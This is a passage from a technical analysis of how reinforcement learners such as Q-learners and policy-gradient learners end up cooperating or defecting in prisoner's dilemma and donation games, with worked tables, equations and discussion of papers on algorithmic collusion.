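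When Q(C) is exactly −1/2, the learner has had equally many 0s and −1s. A standard result about random walks gives the chance that the 0s ever get ahead as 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Each additional −1 divides this chance by 19, so after three more it is below one in 100,000. These figures are upper limits, because Q(C) would also have to overtake Q(D), which is somewhat above −1/2.

The estimates then approach the values for a permanent D phase, −0.95 for C and −0.45 for D. Krueger and colleagues report −0.92 for C, and early cooperation can explain the difference. A learner that defects for nearly 3,000 rounds plays C about 150 times while exploring, and five rewards of 0 from its first rounds are enough to raise the average for C from −0.95 to −0.92.

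### Why cooperating learners stay where the estimates are equal

The ten cooperating learners each had two estimates that were about equal, so none clearly preferred C. This puts them at the indifference boundary, where the greedy action switches. They stay near it because a learner on either side moves back toward it.

Suppose a learner has played C in 2,580 rounds and D in 420, and both estimates are about −0.07, with C slightly ahead. Most of its rounds are now Cs that follow Cs. These earn 0, which is so close to the existing average that Q(C) hardly moves. About once in twenty rounds the learner tries D and earns 1/2, which raises Q(D) by 0.57/421, or about 0.0014. If C's lead is smaller than that, D becomes the greedy action; otherwise the switch takes a few more exploratory Ds. C cannot keep a large lead indefinitely, because the Ds in a long C phase earn 0.45 on average and pull Q(D)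 up towards that value.

Once D is the greedy action, each further D follows a D and earns −1/2. Each one lowers Q(D) by about 0.0010, so two more than cancel the gain from the exploratory move, and C is the greedy action again after two or three rounds. The first C after a D earns −1, but with 2,580 Cs in the average, this lowers Q(C) by only 0.0004. Cooperation then continues until the next exploratory D restarts the cycle.

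The position on the boundary also fixes how often the learner cooperates. Let p be its cooperation rate over a long run. The hidden move is the learner's own previous action, so it is C at the same rate p. The average reward per round is therefore

p × 1 − p × 1/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

If both actions have the same average Q, this must also be the average over all rounds:

Q = p/2 − 1/2

With Q = −0.07, p is 0.86. That agrees with the figure from counting switches between C and D, and with the plotted runs.

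There is a ceiling on p as well. Let s be the share of all rounds in which the learner plays C after D. In the long run it plays D after C equally often. The averages are then

Q(C) = −s/p

Q(D) = −1/2 + s/(1 − p)

and they are equal when s = p(1 − p)/2. An unbroken run of Cs therefore lasts p/s = 2/(1 − p) rounds on average. But exploration alone ends a run of Cs with probability ε/2 in every round, so the average run can't be longer than 2/ε. It follows that

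p ≤ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, a learner on the boundary cannot cooperate in more than 90% of rounds. At p = 0.86, the runs of C average about 14 rounds. They would average 20 if only exploration ended them, but some end early because the −1 for returning to C puts D ahead again.

### The small-step approximation

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* offers a general way to calculate such resting points. It treats the learner's steps as so small that the random ups and downs cancel and only the expected movement of the estimates remains. An ordinary differential equation describes this movement on either side of the boundary. The direction jumps at the boundary itself, so there the paper uses a differential inclusion, which allows any mixture of the two directions. If both directions point back towards the boundary, one mixture keeps the estimates on it, and that mixture gives the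 share of time the learner spends in each kind of phase.

In the own-past game with ε = 0.1, the resting point is the upper limit from the long-phase calculation, with 94% of the time spent in C phases, a cooperation rate of about 0.89 and both estimates at about −0.053. The simulated cooperation rate (0.86) and estimates (−0.07) are slightly lower because D phases at the boundary last only two or three rounds. Longer runs do not remove the difference, because the changes in Q(D) from an exploratory D and from the Ds that follow it shrink in the same proportion, so the D phases stay just as short.

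The equations have a second solution, in which the learner spends only 6% of the time in C phases and both estimates are about −0.45. This solution is unstable. In a D phase there, Q(D) stays at its long-run value, while each exploratory C earns about −0.95 and pulls Q(C) further down, so a small lead for D grows. This is consistent with the thirty runs, none of which had an intermediate outcome.

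The relation between Q and p, the 90% ceiling and the low probability of leaving defection follow from the rules of the game, but the one-in-three share comes only from simulation. Whether a cooperating learner could collapse after a very long time is only partly settled. For the learner above with 2,580 Cs, Q(C) could reach −1/2 only after more than 2,200 additional Cs that follow a D, even if no additional C followed a C. The many past rewards in its averages make a late collapse very unlikely, but this does not prove that cooperation lasts for ever.

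Cooperating learners are also unusual in that their estimates settle down but their greedy action never does. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study related problems, in which the environment's response can depend on the learner's policy. They prove that their setting always has a "ratifiable" policy, roughly one that still looks best once the learner has adopted it, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it and so does not converge at all. In the own-past game, defection is the ratifiable policy, and twenty learners reached it. The other ten kept switching, even though convergence is possible in this game.

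### A slower opponent and a shorter memory

The closest independent simulation is in *Learned Collusion*. A single Q-learner with ε-greedy exploration plays against a fixed automaton whose state it cannot see. The automaton behaves like a slow tit-for-tat player. It switches from its good state to its bad state with probability 0.01 when the learner cooperates and 0.05 when the learner defects. It switches back with probability 0.05 when the learner cooperates, and never when the learner defects. A learner that always cooperates finds it in the good state five-sixths of the time.

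In one version the learner earns 2 for C and 2.5 for D in the good state, and 0.5 for C and 1 for D in the bad state. This is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Always cooperating would earn 1.75 per round and always defecting 1. The simulations started from an unfavourable position, with D slightly ahead and the automaton in its bad state. Over twelve combinations of step size and exploration rate, the learners earned between 1.07 and 1.26, only slightly more than they would have earned by always defecting.

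The paper calls the bad outcome a Q-trap. An example with somewhat different payoffs shows how a learner falls into one. The learner starts with C ahead and cooperates for about 600 rounds, until the automaton spends long enough in its bad state to pull Q(C) below Q(D). The learner then enters what the paper calls a disorganised phase. Both estimates are still high from the automaton's time in its good state, and each falls only when the learner takes that action, so the learner alternates quickly between C and D as both estimates fall. If the automaton returns to its good state soon enough, cooperation resumes. If not, Q(C) falls below 1, the reward for defecting in the bad state. From then on, the learner still tries C occasionally to explore, but only finds again that C is worse.

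The near-equality of the estimates, the dependence on the start and the lock-in to defection all appear with a different opponent too. The main difference is that these learners average with a constant step size, so old rewards gradually lose weight. A bad spell can therefore erase the advantage built up over 600 rounds of cooperation, whereas 2,580 Cs give a learner with plain averages more protection. The constant step size also makes it possible to escape from a trap if both the step size and the exploration rate are high, but a learner that escapes usually falls back before long.

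Prisoner's dilemma payoffs create a further obstacle. If the automaton returns to its good state while the learner is playing D, the learner earns 2.5 and Q(D) rises sharply. The learner therefore keeps defecting, and the automaton soon goes back to its bad state.

### Learners that adjust a policy directly

Krueger and colleagues began with REINFORCE rather than Q-learning. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method that stores no estimate for each action. The learner has a single number that determines its probability of playing C, and after each round it makes the action it just took more or less likely, depending on the reward. With γ = 0, these learners almost always defected.

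The reason is a short calculation. If the learner currently plays C with probability p, the expected change in the log-odds of C is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward for C − average reward for D)

where both averages are taken under the learner's present policy. The hidden move came from nearly the same policy but a separate random draw, so Δ is about 0, as it is within a single phase. The difference in brackets is then −c, and the expected change is always towards D. A policy-gradient learner uses each reward once and then discards it. It never combines rewards from a cooperative period with rewards from a period of defection, so confounding has no opportunity to build up. (The previous round does change the policy slightly, which leaves a small correlation when the learning rate is high.)

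Adding population-based training changed the result. After every interval of T rounds, the learners were ranked by their reward in the last round, and the worst 20% received copies of the policies and learning rates of the best 20%. All the learning rates were then varied at random. Large populations with short intervals often ended up cooperating. The same happened in a companion test that used predictions instead of actions, where a deliberately bad prediction made a later one easier.

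*Non-myopia stories* explains such results by the outer loop's longer time horizon. Selection between learners can favour behaviour that helps across several episodes, even though the inner learning rule can only reinforce what helps within one. Krueger and colleagues propose this as one of two mechanisms. To isolate it, they replaced the copying step with a second REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, so the longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is the correlation between a learner's policy and its previous action. The Q-learning runs were the control for this mechanism, because a myopic Q-learner can exploit the correlation but has no outer loop.

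Krueger and colleagues illustrate the case T = 1 with five learners, A1 to A5, that have no learning rule of their own and change only by copying. All of them cooperate and earn 0. Then A1 switches to D and earns 1/2, the best score, so the procedure replaces A2 with a copy of A1. In the next round A2 earns 1/2, because its own previous action was C, while A1 earns −1/2. The procedure then replaces A1 with a copy of A2, and the paper describes this as a repeating cycle.

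Following the rules for a few more rounds gives a different result. By then A1 and A2 are both defectors, so copying one over the other changes nothing.

| Round | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Copy at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, earns 1/2 | C, earns 0 | C, earn 0 | A1 over A2 |
| 2 | D, earns −1/2 | D, earns 1/2 | C, earn 0 | A2 over A1, no change |
| 3 | D, earns −1/2 | D, earns −1/2 | C, earn 0 | A3 over A1 |
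| 4 | C, earns −1 | D, earns −1/2 | C, earn 0 | A3 over A1, no change |
| 5 | C, earns 0 | D, earns −1/2 | C, earn 0 | A3 over A2 |
| 6 | C, earns 0 | C, earns −1 | C, earn 0 | A3 over A2, no change |
| 7 | C, earns 0 | C, earns 0 | C, earn 0 | |

Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out, which supports the paper's conclusion more strongly than a repeating cycle would. A defector has the best score for exactly one round, and after that its own past actions lower its score. Selection depends only on the latest reward, but that reward depends partly on the learner's earlier actions.

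The reverse case is much less favourable to cooperation. If all five defect and A1 switches to C, it earns −1 while the others earn −1/2, and the procedure replaces it before it can benefit from having cooperated. So this kind of selection can preserve cooperation more easily than it can create it, and here too the result depends on the starting policies. Krueger and colleagues drew these at random. In a population of 10, the most cooperative starting policy typically plays C about 82% of the time, and in a population of 1,000 about 96%. They similarly attribute the effect of population size to large populations being more likely to contain exceptional cooperators for selection to copy. The interval between copying steps matters because each learner's own rule keeps pushing it towards D during that time. Moving the learners between separate copies of the game, a method called context swapping,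 brought cooperation back to nearly the level of the plain learners and eliminated it from the Q-learning runs.

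## Following the estimates when two learners play each other

In the own-past game, the present action and the hidden move come from the same pair of estimates, so they usually belong to the same phase. Two separate learners have separate estimates and explore independently, but their phases can also coincide, as Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They call this statistical link between the estimates of independent learners spontaneous coupling. Without it, we would expect each learner to discover that D is better by c and stop cooperating.

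In their game, Alice and Bob have two dollars each and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each gets 2g if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. This is a donation game with b = g, c = 2 − g and k = 2, so a larger g lowers the cost of cooperation relative to its benefit.

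Both players use ε-greedy Q-learning with a constant step size α. They see only their own rewards and have no memory of earlier rounds. Their discount factor γ can be above 0, but this gives them no foresight. A learner without memory is always in the same situation, so Q-learning adds the same term, γ times the higher estimate, to the reward for either action.

### One cycle, round by round

With g = 1.8, a player earns 3.6 when both cooperate, 3.8 for defecting alone, 1.8 for cooperating alone and 2 when both defect. The table shows one cycle from illustrative starting estimates. It uses α = 0.05 and sets γ = 0 to keep the numbers small.

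| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's Q(C) | Alice's Q(D) | Bob's Q(C) | Bob's Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.510 | 3.500 | 3.510 | 3.400 |
| 1 | D (exploratory), earns 3.8 | C, earns 1.8 | 3.510 | 3.515 | 3.425 | 3.400 |
| 2 | D, earns 3.8 | C, earns 1.8 | 3.510 | 3.529 | 3.343 | 3.400 |
| 3 | D, earns 2 | D, earns 2 | 3.510 | 3.453 | 3.343 | 3.330 |
| 4 | C, earns 3.6 | C, earns 3.6 | 3.515 | 3.453 | 3.356 | 3.330 |

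Alice's exploratory D gives her a high enough reward to put her Q(D) just above her Q(C), so she defects again in round 2. Bob gets only 1.8 for cooperating in each of these two rounds, which lowers his Q(C) below his Q(D), so he defects too in round 3. Joint defection gives each player 2, far less than either player's estimate for D. One round of it lowers each player's Q(D) below their Q(C), and both return to C in round 4. They keep cooperating until one of them explores D again, which starts another cycle.

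Alice's Q(C) did not change while she was defecting, because she only updates the estimate for the action she takes. It still reflects what C earned while Bob was cooperating. She would have earned 1.8 from C in round 3, but by the time she next plays it, Bob is cooperating again.

The return to cooperation can also fail. If Alice goes back to C one round before Bob, she earns 1.8 and he earns 3.8, which raises his estimate for D. They need more joint defection before both try C again, and each failed attempt lowers an estimate for C. If a learner's Q(C) falls below 2, the reward for joint defection, that estimate rarely recovers, just as a Q(C) below −1/2 rarely did in the own-past game.

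How soon this happens depends on the payoffs. At g = 1.8, a typical Q(C) during cooperation is 3.51, which falls below 2 only after 42 unreturned cooperative moves with no joint cooperation in between. At g = 1.2, the typical value is about 2.34, which falls below 2 after seven such moves.

### Equations for a phase of cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza study these cycles with the same small-step approximation as in the own-past game. To justify it, they make the rounds n times as frequent and have each round change the estimates by 1/n as much. They prove that as n grows, the path of the estimates approaches the solution of a differential equation, as long as the greedy actions stay the same.

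They also assume that Alice and Bob start with identical estimates. The equations then treat both players alike, so their estimates remain identical and they are always in the same phase. When C is the greedy action for both, each player's estimates follow

dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) × [(1 − ε/2)b − c + k + γQ(C) − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) × [(1 − ε/2)b + k + γQ(C) − Q(D)]

The factor before each bracket is the speed of updating, which equals the step size times the probability that the learner takes the action. The bracket is what the action currently brings, including the discounted term, minus the estimate. Since the other player cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2, the average benefit received is (1 − ε/2)b.

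In a D phase the two speeds change places, the other player cooperates with probability ε/2, and γQ(D) replaces γQ(C).

### Unequal speeds as the cause

The equations show what happens at the indifference boundary, where both estimates have the same value q. Let s_C and s_D be the speeds for the two actions, and let G be the bracket for D, that is, the amount by which D currently brings more than q. The bracket for C is then G − c, because C always earns c less. The lead of C over D therefore changes at the rate

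s_C(G − c) − s_D·G = (s_C − s_D)G − s_C·c

If the speeds are equal, the first term disappears and the rate is −s_C·c. C's estimate then falls relative to D's in both kinds of phase, so the learner moves into the D phase and stays there. This argument holds however often the other player cooperates. Even perfectly synchronised learners can learn to defect if they update both estimates at the same speed, so equal speeds can also serve as a remedy.

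With unequal speeds, the first term can outweigh the second. In a D phase after a period of cooperation, D earns much less than its estimate, so G is negative. D's estimate also updates faster, so s_C − s_D is negative too. Their product is positive, and C's estimate gains on D's. Although C would earn even less than D at that moment, its estimate falls much more slowly.

This is the confounding from the earlier calculation, described in terms of the updates. Unlike learners with upper-confidence-bound rules, whose exploration can become coordinated, Alice and Bob explore at random and independently, so they are linked only through their estimates.

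The effect also occurs with exploration rules other than ε-greedy and in games other than the investment game. Banchio and Mantegazza consider a broad class of learning rules that keep one value per action and whose speeds may depend on which action is greedy. They prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, a range of speeds produces a resting point on the indifference boundary when both learners have the same rule and the same start.

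### Sliding along the boundary

At the boundary, Banchio and Mantegazza again mix the directions of movement from the two sides, a method they take from the mathematician A. F. Filippov. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the boundary has three parts.

| Common value q of the estimates | In a C phase | In a D phase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.50 | D catches up | C catches up | The estimates stay on the boundary |
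| Between 2.10 and 3.50 | C's lead grows | C catches up | The estimates cross into the C phase |
| Below 2.10 | C's lead grows | D's lead grows | The estimates move away on either side |

Above 3.50, estimates on either side of the boundary return to it. In the actual game, they cross it back and forth in cycles like the one in the first table. The cycles shrink as the steps get smaller, and in the limit the estimates slide along the boundary.

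The estimates stop sliding along the boundary at q = 3.51. There, D's estimate catches up with C's at a rate of 0.0094α during a C phase, while C's catches up with D's at 1.27α during a D phase, about 134 times as fast. The estimates can stay on the boundary only if the learners spend about 134 times as long in C phases as in D phases, or 99.3% of the time. Because the learners still explore, they play C in about 94% of rounds.

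The same point follows from the pooled averages, which are equal when Δ = c/b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the share of time in C phases that is identical to the upper limit for λ in the earlier calculation. In the small-step limit, two symmetric learners therefore have the same cooperative resting point as one learner playing against its own past.

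### Two outcomes and a threshold

The main result of Banchio and Mantegazza for this game, their Proposition 1, covers all symmetric starts. The critical exploration rate is

ε = 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At or above this critical rate, all starting estimates lead to the same steady state, in which D is the greedy action. Below it, some starting estimates lead to defection and others lead to the resting point on the boundary. The set of starting estimates that lead to each outcome is called its basin of attraction. At g = 1.8, the critical rate is about 0.67.

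Since b = g and c = 2 − g, this is the threshold 1 − √(c/b) again. Two sentences elsewhere in the paper reverse the inequality, as if cooperation required a high exploration rate. The proposition states it correctly, and Geng and colleagues obtain the same condition for any b and c.

| g | c/b | Critical exploration rate | Share of time in C phases at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | no cooperative resting point |
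| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

(At g = 1.1 the critical rate is 0.095 before rounding, slightly below 0.1.)

The discount factor does not appear in the threshold. In the equations at the boundary, γ occurs only as (1 − γ)q. Compared with γ = 0, a higher γ therefore multiplies the value of q at each resting point by 1/(1 − γ) and leaves the directions of movement there unchanged. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, both actions have a value of 35.1 at the cooperative resting point, compared with 3.51 at γ = 0. At the defecting resting point, Q(D) is 20.9 and Q(C) is 20.7. Because these learners have a cooperative resting point even at γ = 0, Alice and Bob do not need to value the future to cooperate.

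Geng and colleagues work out the basins when exploration is rare. Learners end at the cooperative resting point if they start with C as the greedy action, or if they start with D as the greedy action but Q(C) is above the long-run value of joint defection. In the second case, Q(D) falls quickly while Q(C) hardly changes, so C becomes greedy before Q(D) has fallen to that value. Learners that start with D as the greedy action and Q(C) below that value keep defecting.

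### Simulations and learners that drift apart

The proposition concerns averaged equations. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) contrast such results with their own in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their results cover the random process itself, for learners that remember the last round. For learners without memory, one has to compare the equations with simulations.

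Banchio and Mantegazza ran their simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, for several values of g, with 100 runs per value according to the text and 1,000 according to a caption. They started all estimates above 2g/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating forever. These starting estimates lie in the cooperative basin whenever there is one, so the simulations are a better test of whether learners keep cooperating than of whether they would learn to cooperate from any starting estimates.

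The paper counts a run as defecting if both players chose D in more than half of the rounds. This happened only at low values of g. At high values, the players cooperated most of the time, with irregular but recurrent spells of defection. For sample runs of 100,000 rounds, the paper reports how often C was the preferred action in the last 20,000. The predicted share of time in C phases came close to the simulated share.

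That agreement is informative because the simulated learners do not meet the assumption behind the prediction. Even if Alice and Bob start with identical estimates, their random draws differ, so their estimates differ after a few rounds. There are then four numbers to follow, and Banchio and Mantegazza find that the equations for them are chaotic for various parameters and starting values. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the individual path.

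Long-run averages can still be predictable. In the paper's numerical analysis, the four estimates stay in a bounded region around a point similar to the symmetric resting point, and the share of time spent cooperating is also similar. But the proof covers only the symmetric case, and the derivation by Geng and colleagues also assumes symmetric learners. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses numerical simulation to extend the model to two learners with different exploration rates.

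The mechanism also appears in a larger game. Banchio and Mantegazza simulate two advertisers that use Q-learning to decide which of three search keywords to bid on. Each advertiser has one keyword where its ads attract the most clicks, and the third keyword is neutral. Bidding on all three is a dominant strategy. Both advertisers learned to do so in more than half of 50 runs, but in 18 runs neither bid on the other's keyword, and each earned an expected 0.6 per round instead of 0.3.

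The market-splitting runs show the same cycle as the prisoner's dilemma runs. Exploration eventually leads one advertiser to bid on the other's keyword. The second advertiser's earnings drop, and it goes back to bidding on everything. Both then earn less, but their estimates for splitting the market are still high, so they return to splitting it.

### What happens in the very long run

Letting the steps become infinitely small removes chance from the model. With steps of a fixed size, a long enough run will include very unlikely sequences of exploratory moves, which can take the learners from cooperation to defection or back. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies this case for learners with γ = 0, who may differ in step size, exploration rate and starting point.

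Without exploration, such learners always settle permanently into a state where both cooperate or both defect. Rare exploration occasionally moves them from one of these states to another. Dolgopolov looks for the stochastically stable states, those in which the learners still spend a positive share of their time as the exploration rate approaches zero. For ε-greedy learners, the only such state is joint defection, with Q(D) equal to the reward for joint defection and Q(C) equal to the reward for cooperating alone.

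The reason is that learners leave the stable state only if both explore at once, whereas they can leave cooperation through exploratory moves by one player at a time. At g = 1.8, the stable state has Q(D) = 2 and Q(C) = 1.8. If Alice alone explores C, she earns 1.8, so her estimate stays the same. Bob's Q(D) rises briefly before returning to 2. Neither player's Q(C) increases unless both explore C in the same round, which has probability proportional to ε². Each single move that leads away from cooperation has probability proportional to ε, so double moves become rarer relative to single ones as ε shrinks.

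The first table shows how exploration by one player can undermine cooperation. Only Alice explored, and Bob's Q(D) fell from 3.40 to 3.33 over the cycle. If she kept exploring and he never did, his Q(D) would fall a little in each cycle, and his Q(C) would have to fall further each time before he switched to D. Eventually his Q(C) would fall below 2, and he would then keep defecting. Normally Bob's own exploratory defections, which earn 3.8, raise his Q(D) again. Cooperation therefore breaks down this way only if, by chance, one player does almost all the exploring for a long time.

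Dolgopolov's result and the small-step analysis differ because they take different limits, and both are correct. As ε approaches zero, the share of time in C phases approaches 1 at the cooperative resting point, whereas in Dolgopolov's model the share of time in defection approaches 1. Banchio and Mantegazza keep ε fixed and shrink the steps, so the lucky runs that end cooperation disappear. Dolgopolov keeps the steps fixed and gives the learners unlimited time, so even very unlikely runs occur. A simulation with α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds is in neither limit, and the observed cooperation is consistent with a state that lasts a long time but not necessarily for ever.

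With another exploration rule, cooperation can be the stable outcome even in unlimited time. Under the logit rule, a learner is less likely to try an action the further its estimate lies below the other one. An exploratory D is then especially unlikely during cooperation, where the gap between the estimates can be as large as b − c. In the defecting state, the gap is only c. To leave that state, both players have to explore C together until Q(C) catches up, and each joint C narrows the gap. Before the l-th of these moves it is

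gap(l) = c − b × (1 − (1 − α)^(l−1))

For two identical logit learners, Dolgopolov's condition for cooperation is that twice the sum of these gaps, added up while they are positive, is less than b − c. If α = 1, one joint move is enough, and the condition becomes 2c < b − c, or c/b < 1/3. Smaller steps require more joint moves and make cooperation harder to reach. At g = 1.8, b − c is 1.6. Twice the sum is 0.67 for α = 0.05, so the condition holds, and 2.5 for α = 0.01, so it fails. A small enough step size always leads to defection, and if the two learners have different step sizes, one slow learner is enough to prevent cooperation.

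Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the result for ε-greedy learners to players with different step sizes, any discount factor below 1 and, in a class of games that includes price competition, more than two actions. Again, only the Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is joint defection, is stochastically stable. The proofs that cover asymmetric learners apply in the limit of rare exploration and unlimited time, so they neither establish nor rule out a long-lasting cooperative phase at a fixed exploration rate.

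Xu and Zhao also find that, in their simulations of price competition, the time the learners take to reach the competitive outcome grows faster than exponentially at high discount factors. They compare the process to a random walk. Each time both sellers abandon a low price, its estimate has fallen, which brings them closer to the competitive outcome, but exploration then raises the estimates for low prices again.

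The investment game suggests why the discount factor so strongly affects how long learners stay near the cooperative resting point. With γ = 0, the estimates for the greedy action at the two resting points are 3.51 and 2.09, about 1.4 apart. With γ = 0.9, they are 35.1 and 20.9, ten times as far apart, but a single reward near the cooperative resting point still moves an estimate by the same amount. The discount factor thus does not affect whether the cooperative resting point exists, but a higher one can greatly lengthen the time learners stay near it.

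## How the exploration rule decides between cooperation and defection

Except for those using the logit rule, the learners so far have explored by picking an action at random at a fixed rate. Douglas and colleagues compare this with other rules and conclude that two learners that explore at random forever end up defecting, while two identical learners that never randomise end up cooperating. Learners whose random exploration dies out can do either.

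These learners keep plain averages, see only their own rewards and start with an estimate of 0 for an untried action. The payoffs are again rescaled so that T = 1 and S = 0, which leaves only R and P, with 1 > R > P > 0. Douglas and colleagues write β for R and γ for P, so their γ is a payoff, not a discount factor. On this scale, a donation game has R = b/(b + c) and P = c/(b + c), so P/R = c/b. For example, if R = 0.8 and P = 0.2, then c/b = 1/4.

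### Synchronicity and covariance

Synchronicity is the paper's term for m_C and m_D, the shares of a player's Cs and Ds that the other side matched.

A C earns R if the other side matches it and 0 otherwise. A D earns P if the other side matches it and 1 otherwise. The averages are therefore

Q(C) = R·m_C

Q(D) = P·m_D + (1 − m_D) = 1 − (1 − P)·m_D

so C has the higher average, as stated earlier, when

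R·m_C + (1 − P)·m_D > 1

R and 1 − P are both below 1, so the left side is always smaller than m_C + m_D. C can therefore look better only if m_C + m_D is above 1. Since m_C is p_C and m_D is 1 − p_D, this condition requires Δ to be positive. Δ has the same sign as the covariance of the two players' actions, because it is that covariance divided by the variance of the player's own action. This gives the theorem of Douglas and colleagues that D has the higher average for every possible R and P if the covariance is zero or negative. Conversely, any positive covariance makes C look better in some prisoner's dilemma with R close enough to 1 and P close enough to 0, but a particular game may require a much larger covariance.

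The covariance is the same for both players, but Δ can differ. Suppose Alice plays C in half of all rounds, Bob plays C in 90%, and both play C together in half. Bob cooperates in every round when Alice does and in 80% of the rounds when she defects, so her Δ is 0.2. Alice cooperates in 56% of the rounds when Bob does and in none when he defects, so his Δ is 0.56. If c/b = 1/4, which lies between these two values, C looks better to Bob and D to Alice.

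### Learners that never stop exploring at random

A persistently random learner takes each action with at least some fixed probability in every round. An ε-greedy learner with constant ε is the standard example. Douglas and colleagues claim that two such ε-greedy learners never learn to collude, by which they mean that C's average reward never becomes permanently higher than D's for both players.

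Read literally, the claim is correct. If C stayed greedy for both players, their exploratory moves would be independent, and with ε = 0.1, R = 0.8 and P = 0.2 the averages would approach

Q(C) = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

Q(D) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96

D would overtake C, so C cannot stay greedy for ever.

The proof that the learners settle on defection has a gap. It shows that, for each of the four combinations of greedy actions, D would have the higher average if that combination lasted forever. But this does not imply the proof's next step, that the estimates always move away from values at which C is greedy. Because of Simpson's paradox, C can have the higher pooled average even when D has the higher average within every phase.

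In this example, D's average would not reach 0.96. If both players switch to D at about the same time once D's average passes 0.76, joint defection soon lowers it again, as in the cycle traced earlier. The phase ends long before the averages get near the limits in the proof.

The cooperating learners in the own-past game behaved this way. Each learner plays that game alone, so their behavior does not refute a claim about two learners. But the same argument, applied phase by phase to that game, would wrongly imply that all thirty learners defect.

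Douglas and colleagues have a second result that is secure. Suppose both players are persistently random and their probabilities of playing C converge together to fixed values. Let p be the other side's limiting probability. The early rounds eventually stop mattering, the actions become uncorrelated, and D leads by

(1 − R)·p + P·(1 − p)

The average gain from defecting, weighted by how often the player meets a cooperator or a defector, is always positive. The result covers ε-greedy learners only if their greedy actions stop switching. It doesn't cover learners that keep moving between a C phase and a D phase, because their probability of cooperating keeps jumping between 0.95 and 0.05.

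In the paper's example of play that does not converge, two players alternate between cooperating with probability 0.99 and 0.51. If R = 0.8 and P = 0.2, D earns 0.2 more than C in both kinds of round, but over all rounds C averages 0.66 and D averages 0.62. Both players keep randomizing, and each always gives the higher probability to the action with the higher average. They follow a fixed schedule and do not learn, so the example shows only that permanent randomness is not enough to guarantee defection.

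In the simulations that Douglas and colleagues plot, with ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the ε-greedy learners did end up defecting. The starting estimate of 0 may be part of the reason. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how it can break up cooperation:

1. Alice and Bob both happen to start with C and cooperate for 100 rounds. Each has an average of 0.8 for C and 0 for the untried D.
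2. Alice explores D and earns 1. D is now her greedy action, and she keeps defecting.
3. Bob earns nothing from C, but he goes on cooperating because his estimate for D is still 0. When he eventually explores D, he earns only 0.2. He switches to D once his average for C has fallen below 0.2, which takes about 300 unreturned Cs.
4. With both defecting, Alice's average for D falls back to 0.8 after about 100 rounds and she tries C again. Bob does not join her. His average for C is stuck just below 0.2, and his Ds never earn less than 0.2.

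Banchio and Mantegazza's learners started with high estimates for both actions. A player in Bob's position then switches to D after a few losses, while its estimate for C is still high, and both players can return to cooperation. Neither paper settles whether two ε-greedy learners with plain averages can keep returning to cooperation indefinitely.

Whether learners cooperate depends on which actions they try when they explore, as well as how often they explore. Xu and Zhao simulated price competition in which some sellers explored only prices that would raise their current profit. If at least one of the two sellers was restricted in this way, or did not explore at all, the pair reached the competitive price in a manageable time. In the random walk described earlier, the estimates then drifted towards the competitive outcome, whereas they usually drifted away from it when both sellers explored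 all prices. However, random fluctuations can also help cooperation among Q-learners that update in batches, according to a finding cited in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026).

### Learners whose exploration ends

A learner that never stops exploring at random still loses reward to exploration long after it has found the better action. Designers therefore often let exploration fade, so that the learner eventually takes only the greedy action. Douglas and colleagues call such learners greedy in the limit. Their exploration ends within a single run, and they may keep whatever action is greedy at that point, unlike in the limit of ever rarer exploration studied by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao.

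The simplest rule is explore-then-commit. The learner flips a fair coin to choose between C and D for t rounds, then always takes the action with the higher average reward. While both players flip coins, their moves are independent and the expected Δ is 0, so cooperation can follow only from a chance association between their moves.

After a single round of exploration, the probability that both commit to C is 1/4, since an untried action counts as 0 and both must have happened to play C. For longer exploration, Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability falls at least exponentially, and they give the approximation exp(−Kt), where

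K = (1 − R + P)² / (2[R² + (1 − P)²] + (1 + R − P)²)

With R = 0.8 and P = 0.2, the numerator is 0.16 and the denominator is 5.12, so K = 1/32. In a donation game, the formula simplifies to K = (c/b)²/2. With the payoffs of the own-past game, K would be 1/8, so chance cooperation would disappear four times as fast.

When both players choose by coin flip for t rounds, the chance association between their actions has a standard deviation of about 1/√t. C looks better if this association exceeds c/b, which is 1/4 here. Both players observe nearly the same association, so they usually commit to the same action. The probability that they cooperate is therefore about the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and this standard deviation exceeds 1/4.

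| Exploration rounds | exp(−t/32) | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

The exponential formula correctly describes how fast the probability declines but overstates the probability itself. By either measure, cooperation would be very rare in this game after a few hundred rounds of exploration.

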